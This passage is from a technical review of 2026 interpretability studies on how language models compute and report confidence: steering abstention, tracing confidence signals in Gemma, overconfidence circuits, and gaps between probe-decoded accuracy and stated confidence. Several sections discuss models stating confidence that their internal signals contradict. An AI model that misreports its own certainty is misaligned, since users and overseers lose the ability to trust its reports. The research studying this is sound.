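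For a better test, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction, until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. Jiang then deleted all these directions at once in the running network, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, deleting a single direction had removed less than 5% of accuracy. Deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets removed less than 4%. The network therefore needed the representations that had seemed unused when only one direction was deleted.

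The improved test also has limitations. On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, it deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size also did serious damage. In larger pretrained models, the procedure usually reached its limit before it had removed all the information. It also removes only what a linear probe can read. One small network lost no accuracy even after linear probes could no longer tell odd from even, so it may have held the answer in a nonlinear form.

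Jiang also found that in Pythia-160M, an open-weight language model fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe performed best at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher who intervenes only at the best layer for decoding could therefore miss a real effect.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a language model uses its confidence, changing that confidence should change whether it answers a question or abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on factual questions with four options, in four phases:

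1. The models had to answer, and the researchers recorded their log-probability confidence and, separately, their stated confidence.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it chose among the five options.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its log-probability confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia articles. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

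For the steering test, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference should not reflect accuracy. They then added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

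Accuracy among the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between these two extremes, which implies that about half of the extra answers were right. Steering therefore changed how often the model answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Consistent with this, probes on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information about correctness that the two confidence measures missed did not help predict abstention. The model's decision to answer seems to depend on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

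It is less clear that the steering vector represents confidence. With the abstain option in the prompt, the researchers counted a question as high-confidence if the probability of the best answer was much higher than the probability of abstaining, so the vector may represent a tendency to answer. They attribute 67% of the vector's effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so the shift in probability is almost the same as the change in behaviour it is meant to explain.

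The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, so abstaining could have meant "none of these". And the models had to answer without reasoning first.

In the fourth phase, the models used their confidence only roughly as instructed. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was already equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%.

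A follow-up partly answers the objection about the steering vector. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) first had Gemma 4 31B answer questions and state its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. The model later saw each answer again and had to commit to it or withdraw it. Steering along a direction for stated confidence, taken from the first stage, changed how often the model withdrew its answers. Kumaran also fitted linear probes to activations from just after the answer, a position that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) had examined by steering stated confidence. The probes predicted the later decision much better than they predicted correctness, with a best AUROC of about 0.94 for the decision, while the AUROC for correctness levelled off at about 0.66.

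### When actions do not follow the decoded belief

An agent can also have the information it needs and still act badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure this by comparing the agent's action with the best one available under its decoded belief:

gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action),

where both expectations use the decoded belief. Suppose a probe gives one state a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Going left is worth 1 in the more likely state and 0 in the other, and going right is worth the reverse. The expected values are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.4.

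The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid that it received as text. Okcu and colleagues decoded its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and inferred the value of each state from the agent's own choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Meanwhile, the probe's accuracy on the exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, so the improvement did not come from a more precise decoded belief about the grid.

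These figures depend heavily on the inferred values. The value model for the stage before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. The value model for the stage after reasoning predicted 45.2%. A large gap before reasoning could therefore be partly due to errors in the inferred values. The prompt also showed the whole grid, so a spread-out decoded belief may reflect the limits of the probe rather than uncertainty in the model. The position probe was also nonlinear.

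The model's answers to direct questions about the grid provide evidence that doesn't depend on the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points to find the model's preferred move and ask six questions about the current state. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move coincided with any of the six answers changing between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it.

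They also tried to change the move directly. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that asserted the second-choice move was correct made the model prefer that move in at least 62.5% of cases, even when it had been almost certain of another. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Steering the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction, although a nonlinear probe could decode how decided the model was from these activations. However, that probe does not identify which move the model prefers, and the model could still draw on all the earlier reasoning. The failed steering is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use these activations.

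The flight task helps separate inaccurate beliefs from poor use of beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues took belief vectors from the model trained on the Bayesian assistant and inserted them into the model trained on users' true choices. The second model's accuracy on the intervention test rose from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with the 0.77 that the first model reached with the same vectors. Better beliefs closed part of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from how the second model turns beliefs into recommendations.

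## How does a language model arrive at the confidence it states?

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind test two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model assesses its answer only when someone asks how sure it is. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it computes a confidence signal while processing the answer, then stores that signal and retrieves it when asked. Both hypotheses concern confidence in an answer the model has already given. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model asked beforehand can only estimate whether it will solve the problem, which is a different quantity.

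### Tracing the signal through Gemma 3 27B

Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, answered 77.4% of a set of trivia questions correctly. In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model each question with the answer it had given, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. The labels separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

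The experiments focus on the line break just after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its label. The model attends only to earlier tokens, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request for confidence, which comes later. If the model computes confidence only on request, the line break may contain information about the answer but no confidence signal. The researchers used the token after the line break as a control.

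As in the abstention study described earlier, the researchers made a steering direction by contrasting 25 high-confidence answers with 25 low-confidence ones, all of them correct. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering the control token had no effect, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain these changes. Steering also had no effect at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, which is evidence against the idea that the model reads its confidence directly from the computation that produced the answer.

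**Patching.** The researchers next replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest label. Then they restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the control token recovered none. The activation at the line break therefore contains enough information to recover some of the confidence even when the answer's embeddings have been replaced. Restoring the activation at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes its output directly from that activation.

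Ablating the activation at the line break by replacing it with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers partly disrupted the confidence reports, so the rest of the network can't fully make up for the lost activation. Ablating the control token in the same way had no such effect.

These results could also be explained more simply if the line break stores the content of the answer and the model judges it later. To test this, the researchers moved the line-break activation from one question to another. If the activation held only content, the swap should disrupt the reported confidence by about the same amount regardless of the confidence in the original answer. Instead, activations from low-confidence answers lowered the reported confidence in high-confidence answers, and the reverse swap raised it in low-confidence ones. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps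 between answers of similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26.

The last experiment traced how the confidence signal moves between token positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The researchers blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the digits, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking attention from the colon to the control token. The researchers conclude that the signal moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, and is not computed afresh at the colon.

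This rules out just-in-time computation more convincingly at the colon than elsewhere. The tokens of the request, which lie between the line break and the colon, could still attend to the answer and pass on an assessment. In a test with the longer prompt, blocking all attention to the answer changed 70% of the labels. When the researchers let only the line break attend to the answer, 40% still changed. So the line break supplies much but not all of the information behind the report, and the model may compute some of the rest on request.

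The experiments also show that Gemma computes its confidence before it is asked to state it, but they don't quite show that it does so while answering. The first sentence of the prompt introduces a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which might be enough to trigger an evaluation.

### More than the probability of the answer's tokens

To test whether the stored signal is just a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were, the researchers computed six such summaries, including the average log-probability and the lowest one. Together, the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line-break activation at layer 40 explained another 38 percentage points. That figure may be too low, because another probe in the same study, with a tuned penalty, explained about 75% of the variance from the line break. However, layer 40 comes well after the layers where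 interventions at the line break had the most effect, so some of what the probe reads there may not influence the stated confidence.

The researchers interpret the extra information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the stated confidence labels predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The main results also held for Qwen2.5-7B and, with one exception, for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but ablation had no effect. Probes could also decode Magistral's confidence from its reasoning text, increasingly well towards the end, so the model could probably still retrieve the information from there when the line break was overwritten.

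### Does stated confidence track correctness or commitment?

Kumaran asked in June 2026 what this confidence signal is about. It was already known from Kumaran and colleagues that steering confidence changes how often a model abstains. The new study compared how well the same confidence reports predict two outcomes: whether the answer is right, and whether the model later commits to it or withdraws it. The measure is

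gap = (AUROC for the decision) − (AUROC for correctness),

so a positive gap means that confidence is more closely related to what the model will do than to whether it is right.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B each took two multiple-choice tests without reasoning, one of short factual questions and one of harder science questions. For numerical confidence, Kumaran left out one of the eight combinations of model and test because more than 98% of the confidence scores were 100.

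| | Confidence labels | Numbers from 0 to 100 | Log-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Median gap | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Combinations with a gap above 0.05 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 8 |

Both forms of stated confidence predicted the decision to answer or abstain better than they predicted correctness. For log-probability confidence, there was no reliable difference between the two. The prompt for the decision warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the pattern was the same.

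A gap can also arise when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and withdraws every answer below 0.7. Its confidence then predicts perfectly which answers it withdraws, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 are right and the other two are wrong, the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.25, even though the model only applied a threshold to its estimate.

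Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that it shares with log-probability confidence, the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. The method fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability confidence, then keeps the remainder. If the line predicts 0.7 and the model states 0.9, the remainder is +0.2. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict neither the decision nor correctness. For the confidence labels, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. The part of log-probability confidence not shared with the labels predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

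This makes it unlikely that the remainder is additional evidence about correctness. But it does not rule out the threshold explanation, because noise in the model's estimate of its chance of being right can affect both the stated confidence and the decision. If that estimate is too low and the model uses it for both, it will state a low confidence and then withdraw the answer, so the error predicts the decision even though it is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran's prediction holds only if the noise affects the stated confidence and not the decision. In the threshold account as Kumaran describes it, however, the model applies the threshold to the stated confidence itself, including the noise. The test shows that something unrelated to correctness affects both the stated confidence and the decision. This could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or a consistent error in the model's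 estimate of its own accuracy.

In Gemma 4's activations, the probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94 just after the answer but only 0.68 at the end of the question, so most of the information appears once the model has an answer to assess. Kumaran also found that the probe directions for the decision and for correctness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and the correctness probe was not very accurate.

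Steering tests this more directly. In the Gemma 4 steering experiment described earlier, Kumaran removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that overlapped with the direction for log-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining part still made the model withdraw more answers. The same test was not possible in Gemma 3 because its two directions were too similar, with a cosine of about 0.80 at the most relevant layer. The two kinds of confidence may therefore be less distinct in some models than in others.

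### The gap in reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the behavioural test on four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on. The models answered four sets of questions, including one of very difficult free-form questions, and their accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. So the pattern does not depend on having the model answer immediately or choose from a list.

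Stated confidence is harder to compare with log-probability confidence in reasoning models, because they have usually settled on one option by the time they write the answer. The probability of that option is then a poor measure of any earlier uncertainty. For two of the tests, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off after 95% of its length and asked for an immediate answer. Suitable probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and in four of these they predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did. Stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the decision after the variance it shared with these probabilities and with correctness was removed. However, this is a weak control if the probabilities miss much of the evidence.

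### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Stated confidence is often too high and poorly related to correctness. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit (the set of components and connections) that produces this overconfidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer three sets of factual questions and state a confidence from 0 to 99 after each answer. They measured how strongly each model favoured high confidence by comparing its pre-softmax scores for a set of high numbers with those for a set of low ones.

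They then replaced wrong answers in the prompt with the correct ones. For the main analysis, they kept only the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and they used an attribution method to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference in confidence. Cutting the 3,000 connections that contributed most, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the leaning towards high confidence. The most important components were feed-forward blocks and a few attention heads in the middle and later layers, acting at the last token of the prompt. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components were the same for all three sets of questions.

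Further replacements suggest that this circuit responds to whether the answer is the model's own, not whether it is right. For example, when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, the Qwen model answered "architect". When the researchers replaced such answers, the leaning towards high confidence fell by a similar amount on average, whether the replacement was the correct answer ("politician", 8.5 points), a paraphrase of it ("political leader", 8.2), a plausible wrong answer ("priest", 7.7) or something unrelated ("board game", 8.7).

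The models' confidence does sometimes respond to correctness. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. When they analysed the cases in which it raised confidence, they found a different circuit, and the two circuits' ten most important components did not overlap. The study therefore identifies a source of overconfidence, but doesn't fully explain how these models arrive at the confidence they state.

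Subtracting the overconfident direction from the ten main components improved calibration. On one set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, the best setting lowered the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROCs, so the gain could come largely from lowering all the confidences, which would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the best Brier scores after steering were 0.263 for Qwen and 0.242 for Llama, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%.

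### Words, abstentions and numbers

A model can also express uncertainty by hedging or by declining to answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that most evaluations have looked at hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared them on the same material, using Qwen3-4B without reasoning. They gave the model short logic stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is certainly in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil could be in either the red or the blue box. The stories determine whether the model should be certain, so the researchers did not need to estimate what the model knows.

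The researchers asked the model for a sentence that could use "is" or "might", for an answer with the option of "I don't know", or for a confidence score from 1 to 5. They then looked for features that distinguish certain from uncertain replies. The features came from transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block using few active units. The researchers ranked the features by both how much more active they were in uncertain cases and how strongly they pushed the output towards words such as "might". They then tripled the activity of the top 20 in the cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

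| | "Is" or "might" | "I don't know" | Score from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly certain in uncertain stories | 14% | 27% | 80% |
| Errors corrected by boosting the features | 32 of 34 | 30 of 82 | 1 of 241 |

The success with "might" is partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected features that promote such words. The effect on abstention is better evidence of a shared uncertainty signal, since "I don't know" contains none of those words. The numerical score hardly responded. When the model was wrong, it gave a score of 5 an average probability of 0.95, so a small shift towards lower scores rarely changed the score it produced.

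*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes recovering some of this information by using the probabilities of the alternative digits as well as the number the model writes. The resulting score can vary between answers even if the model always writes 5. The 80% figure may exaggerate the difference between the formats. The model was asked how confident it was "about the answer to the yes/no question", and a model highly confident that the story left the question open could reasonably have replied with a 5.

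Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it. Suppressing the 20 uncertainty features in logic stories where the model had correctly hedged reduced its accuracy from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 most important certainty features in the other stories changed nothing. The evidence is limited to one small model. In the logic stories, the researchers also boosted the uncertainty features only where the model had made a mistake. Boosting them in every story might have made it hedge when it should have been certain. The researchers boosted the features on all 140 questions in a separate set about whether probable and improbable events could happen. Replies about improbable events became much less certain, but some replies about probable events also moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain".

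### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

The studies' findings on where this process takes place are fairly consistent. In Gemma 3, the signal appears after the answer and reaches the final position about halfway through the layers. The circuit in the two smaller models acts at the final position, mostly in later layers, so it may turn a stored signal into a number and raise that number in the process. The studies also agree that stated confidence reflects more than the answer's probability. Zhao and colleagues found little overlap between the confidence circuit and the one that retrieves the fact, which is consistent with the finding that steering just before the answer failed in Gemma.

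The studies disagree more about what the signal represents. If a model evaluates how well an answer fits the question, it should give "politician" more confidence than "board game". The replacement experiment found no such difference, which fits Kumaran's later view that confidence reflects a commitment to the answer already given. But the experiment's small models and selected cases may not be typical. How well stated confidence predicts correctness also depends on the type of question. Gemma 3 27B used the same ten labels in both DeepMind studies, but their AUROC for correctness was a moderately good 0.71 on open trivia questions and 0.56, close to chance, on factual questions with four options.

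The accounts of overconfidence also seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues trace it to a compact circuit, while Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute certainty to a broad set of shared features that no small intervention could disturb. Part of the difference is that the studies count different units. Most of the ten components in the Qwen circuit are whole feed-forward blocks, and a single block can contain thousands of transcoder features, so even a circuit of ten components could involve a broad set of features. The studies also looked at different outputs, since one traced numbers and the other traced words. The choice of output appears to matter, because the feature boost that turned "is" into "might" left the numerical score almost unchanged.

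## When a probe and a stated confidence disagree, is the model misreporting?

A probe may predict fairly well how often a model will get a question right even when the model's stated confidence is far too high. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, conclude from such a mismatch that the model's activations already encode how likely it is to be right, and they describe overconfidence as a failure to read out that signal.

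### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions. They prompted the models to solve a problem, to rate their confidence that they could solve it, or to do both.

The model answered each question 50 times, and its accuracy was the fraction of right answers. Ridge regressions were fitted to predict accuracy and stated confidence from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for accuracy reached an R-squared of 0.55 on test questions and the probe for stated confidence reached 0.85.

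The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model's activations probably represent its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

Miao and Ungar also compared two directions, one computed as the average high-confidence activation minus the average low-confidence activation, and the other computed the same way for high and low accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence.

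The prompts make that explanation doubtful. The joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and the activations are recorded before the model writes either, so later reasoning can't have contaminated them. The instruction to solve the problem may still have had some effect. The directions would also point in opposite ways if the model stated higher confidence on questions it tended to get wrong.

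### Steering the stated confidence to match the probe

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. To find a steering direction for stated confidence, they first gave the model each question with 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt. One version told it to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for stated confidences below 25% from the average for those above 75%, and averaged these differences over all questions. On mathematics problems, steering along this direction moved the base Llama model's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

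The full method has four steps:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activation at the end of the question, and isotonic regression corrects its estimate.
2. On validation questions, the researchers measure the average confidence that each steering strength produces.
3. For a new question, they pick the strength that should produce the probe's estimate.
4. They ask for the model's confidence 50 times under this steering and average the results.

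On mathematics problems, steering lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The unsteered confidence was not corrected using labelled data, so part of the gain could come from the labels, as in the earlier comparisons.

The steering makes the model output whatever confidence the researchers choose, but this doesn't test whether the model internally represented its chance of being right. If the researchers had taken the number from a textbook's difficulty ratings, the stated confidence would have followed those ratings just as well.

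The steering direction probably also has little to do with accuracy. Each subtraction compares activations for the same question, so anything that makes one question harder than another cancels out. This leaves mostly the effect of the added instructions. The high and low groups come from different prompt wordings, although Miao and Ungar write that the comparison controls for wording too.

### What perpendicular directions mean

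A cosine near zero between two directions is weak evidence that they are unusually separate, as with the two probes in Kumaran's study. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017 in magnitude.

Perpendicular weights also don't imply unrelated readings. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One probe has weights (1, 0) and so reads the first coordinate, while another has weights (0, 1) and reads the second. The weights have a cosine of 0, but the readings have a correlation of 0.9. In general, for weight vectors u and v and activations with covariance matrix Σ,

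correlation of the readings = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

This equals the ordinary cosine only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. They then tested the probes on other datasets. The formula above explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because probes with highly correlated readings must rank the test examples similarly.

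The weights can also point away from the direction in which the network encodes the property. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a filter, the weights that best predict a property from the activation, from a pattern, which is how the activation changes with the property. Up to scale, the filter is Σ⁻¹ times the pattern. In the example with two coordinates, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the patterns (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.99.

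In practice, the filter and the pattern differ considerably. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for each of 150 probes and found a median cosine of 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B, even though both vectors described the same property in the same activations. The difference between class averages matched the pattern almost exactly. This may help explain why Miao and Ungar found a cosine of +0.26 between differences of averages but close to zero between probe weights, although the prompts also differed.

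Miao and Ungar anticipate part of this objection. In an appendix, they extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence at each layer and compared the two sets in several ways. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, close to the 79° expected for random sets, which has the same weakness as the small cosine. The other tests are more informative:

- The most strongly correlated weighted sums of the two sets had a correlation of at most 0.40 at any layer.
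- After the researchers removed the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R-squared.
- After they removed the confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%.

These results rule out a correlation as high as the 0.9 in the example, at least within the extracted directions. Some overlap is still possible, particularly at layers where the accuracy probe lost about a quarter of its R-squared. The accuracy signal was also weaker here than in the main experiment. The part of its R-squared that the confidence directions could not account for was only 0.17 to 0.28.

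But a weak correlation between the probes' readings is little evidence of how the network is organised. If stated confidence is only loosely related to accuracy across questions, then good probes for the two must have loosely related readings, whatever the network does internally. The geometry is therefore largely a consequence of the behaviour it is meant to explain. A more informative experiment would change the activations along the accuracy direction and check whether the stated confidence changes. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction.

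### What the correctness labels contribute

The accuracy probe was trained on graded answers, which the model did not have. Suppose a model represents whether a problem is about algebra or geometry, and it gets 80% of the algebra problems and 30% of the geometry problems right. The probe will learn to output 0.8 for algebra and 0.3 for geometry. It will be perfectly calibrated, even if the model has no estimate of its own accuracy on either topic. In that case, the information about accuracy came from the labels, even though the probe seems to have found it in the model.

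One reply is to test the probe on kinds of question that were not in its training data, because it can't have learned the model's accuracy on those from the labels. Correctness probes often do badly on this test, as the earlier results on transfer show. Another reply is to train the probe on labels that don't depend on the right answers, as was done for the semantic entropy probes, but those probes don't predict correctness directly.

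The best reply is to find the same information in the model's own output, which can be read without fitting a probe. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did this with Qwen3-0.6B. They gave the model 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from the stated premises, and asked whether each one did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, though it was trained only on arguments with other logical structures.

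The model's output probabilities contained most of this information. The difference between the model's YES and NO logits had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. It was higher for valid conclusions but positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered YES. Subtracting a fitted constant from the difference raised accuracy to 81%. Setting the cut-off at the median did the same, and this requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

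This answers the label objection for that task, since the labels can't have created a signal that was already in the output. But it also means the activations hold much less information that the output lacks. The probe's AUROC exceeded that of the output scores by 0.076 for the smallest model, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. The output did still lack some information, since on the 82 conclusions that a 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, a probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

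The task has exact labels and one-word answers, so the results may not carry over to ordinary questions. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUROC 0.947 against 0.818 under the strictest grading).

Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens, which had an ECE of 0.68 or more, but they report no AUROC for that probability. Their results therefore don't show how much of the accuracy signal was missing from the output. They also report no classifier based on the question's text, so we can't tell how much of the probe's R-squared of 0.55 reflects recognisably hard problems.

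### Corrupted steps that stated confidence ignores

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied a different kind of mismatch. They gave language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, such as a number that was one too high or ten times too large. They checked whether a probe could detect the planted error and whether the model's stated confidence reflected it.

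The experiment covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which was tested both with and without reasoning. Probes distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. They still scored above 0.91 on a type of error missing from their training data. The models without reasoning never hedged, and when asked for a confidence score they mostly gave one of two extreme values. Answers given high confidence were wrong about as often as those given low confidence.

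The probes' success is weaker evidence than it appears that the models knew about the errors. A probe on the average of the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the processing of tokens after the error, but no processing has happened at that stage. The average depends only on which tokens are in the conversation, so much of the detection could come from telltale numbers or wording, although probes on later layers did perform better.

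The probe and the stated confidence also have different targets, since the probe detects an error in an earlier step and the confidence score is supposed to reflect whether an answer is right. The models without reasoning got only 23% to 31% of the clean problems right, and the planted errors lowered this by at most 8 percentage points. A model that detected an error should therefore have lowered its confidence only slightly. Its extreme scores were badly wrong whether or not it detected the error.

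Goel and colleagues also tested whether the probe could predict which planted errors would make the model wrong on a problem it got right without the error. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. This result is based on few cases, because the models got so few problems right even without planted errors. If the 258 responses per model were divided evenly among the three conditions, at most about 27 problems could have gone from right to wrong.

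In a further test, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The share of cases that triggered an alarm fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but overall accuracy did not improve. They therefore claim only that the corruption is decodable, not that the models use the signal.

### When a decoded quantity counts as a belief

To say that a model knows something but fails to report it is to attribute a belief to the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief:

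- **Accuracy:** the decoded values are mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** they are logically consistent or obey the rules of probability, and rewording a statement doesn't change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on the representation to decide what to output, in the way an agent would draw on a belief.

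A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees, and no condition is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had classified simple statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added statements containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negated statements. The probes had apparently found a property that coincided with truth only in the original data. Coherence isn't enough either, because many properties besides the model's own belief are coherent, such as what most people in some group believe.

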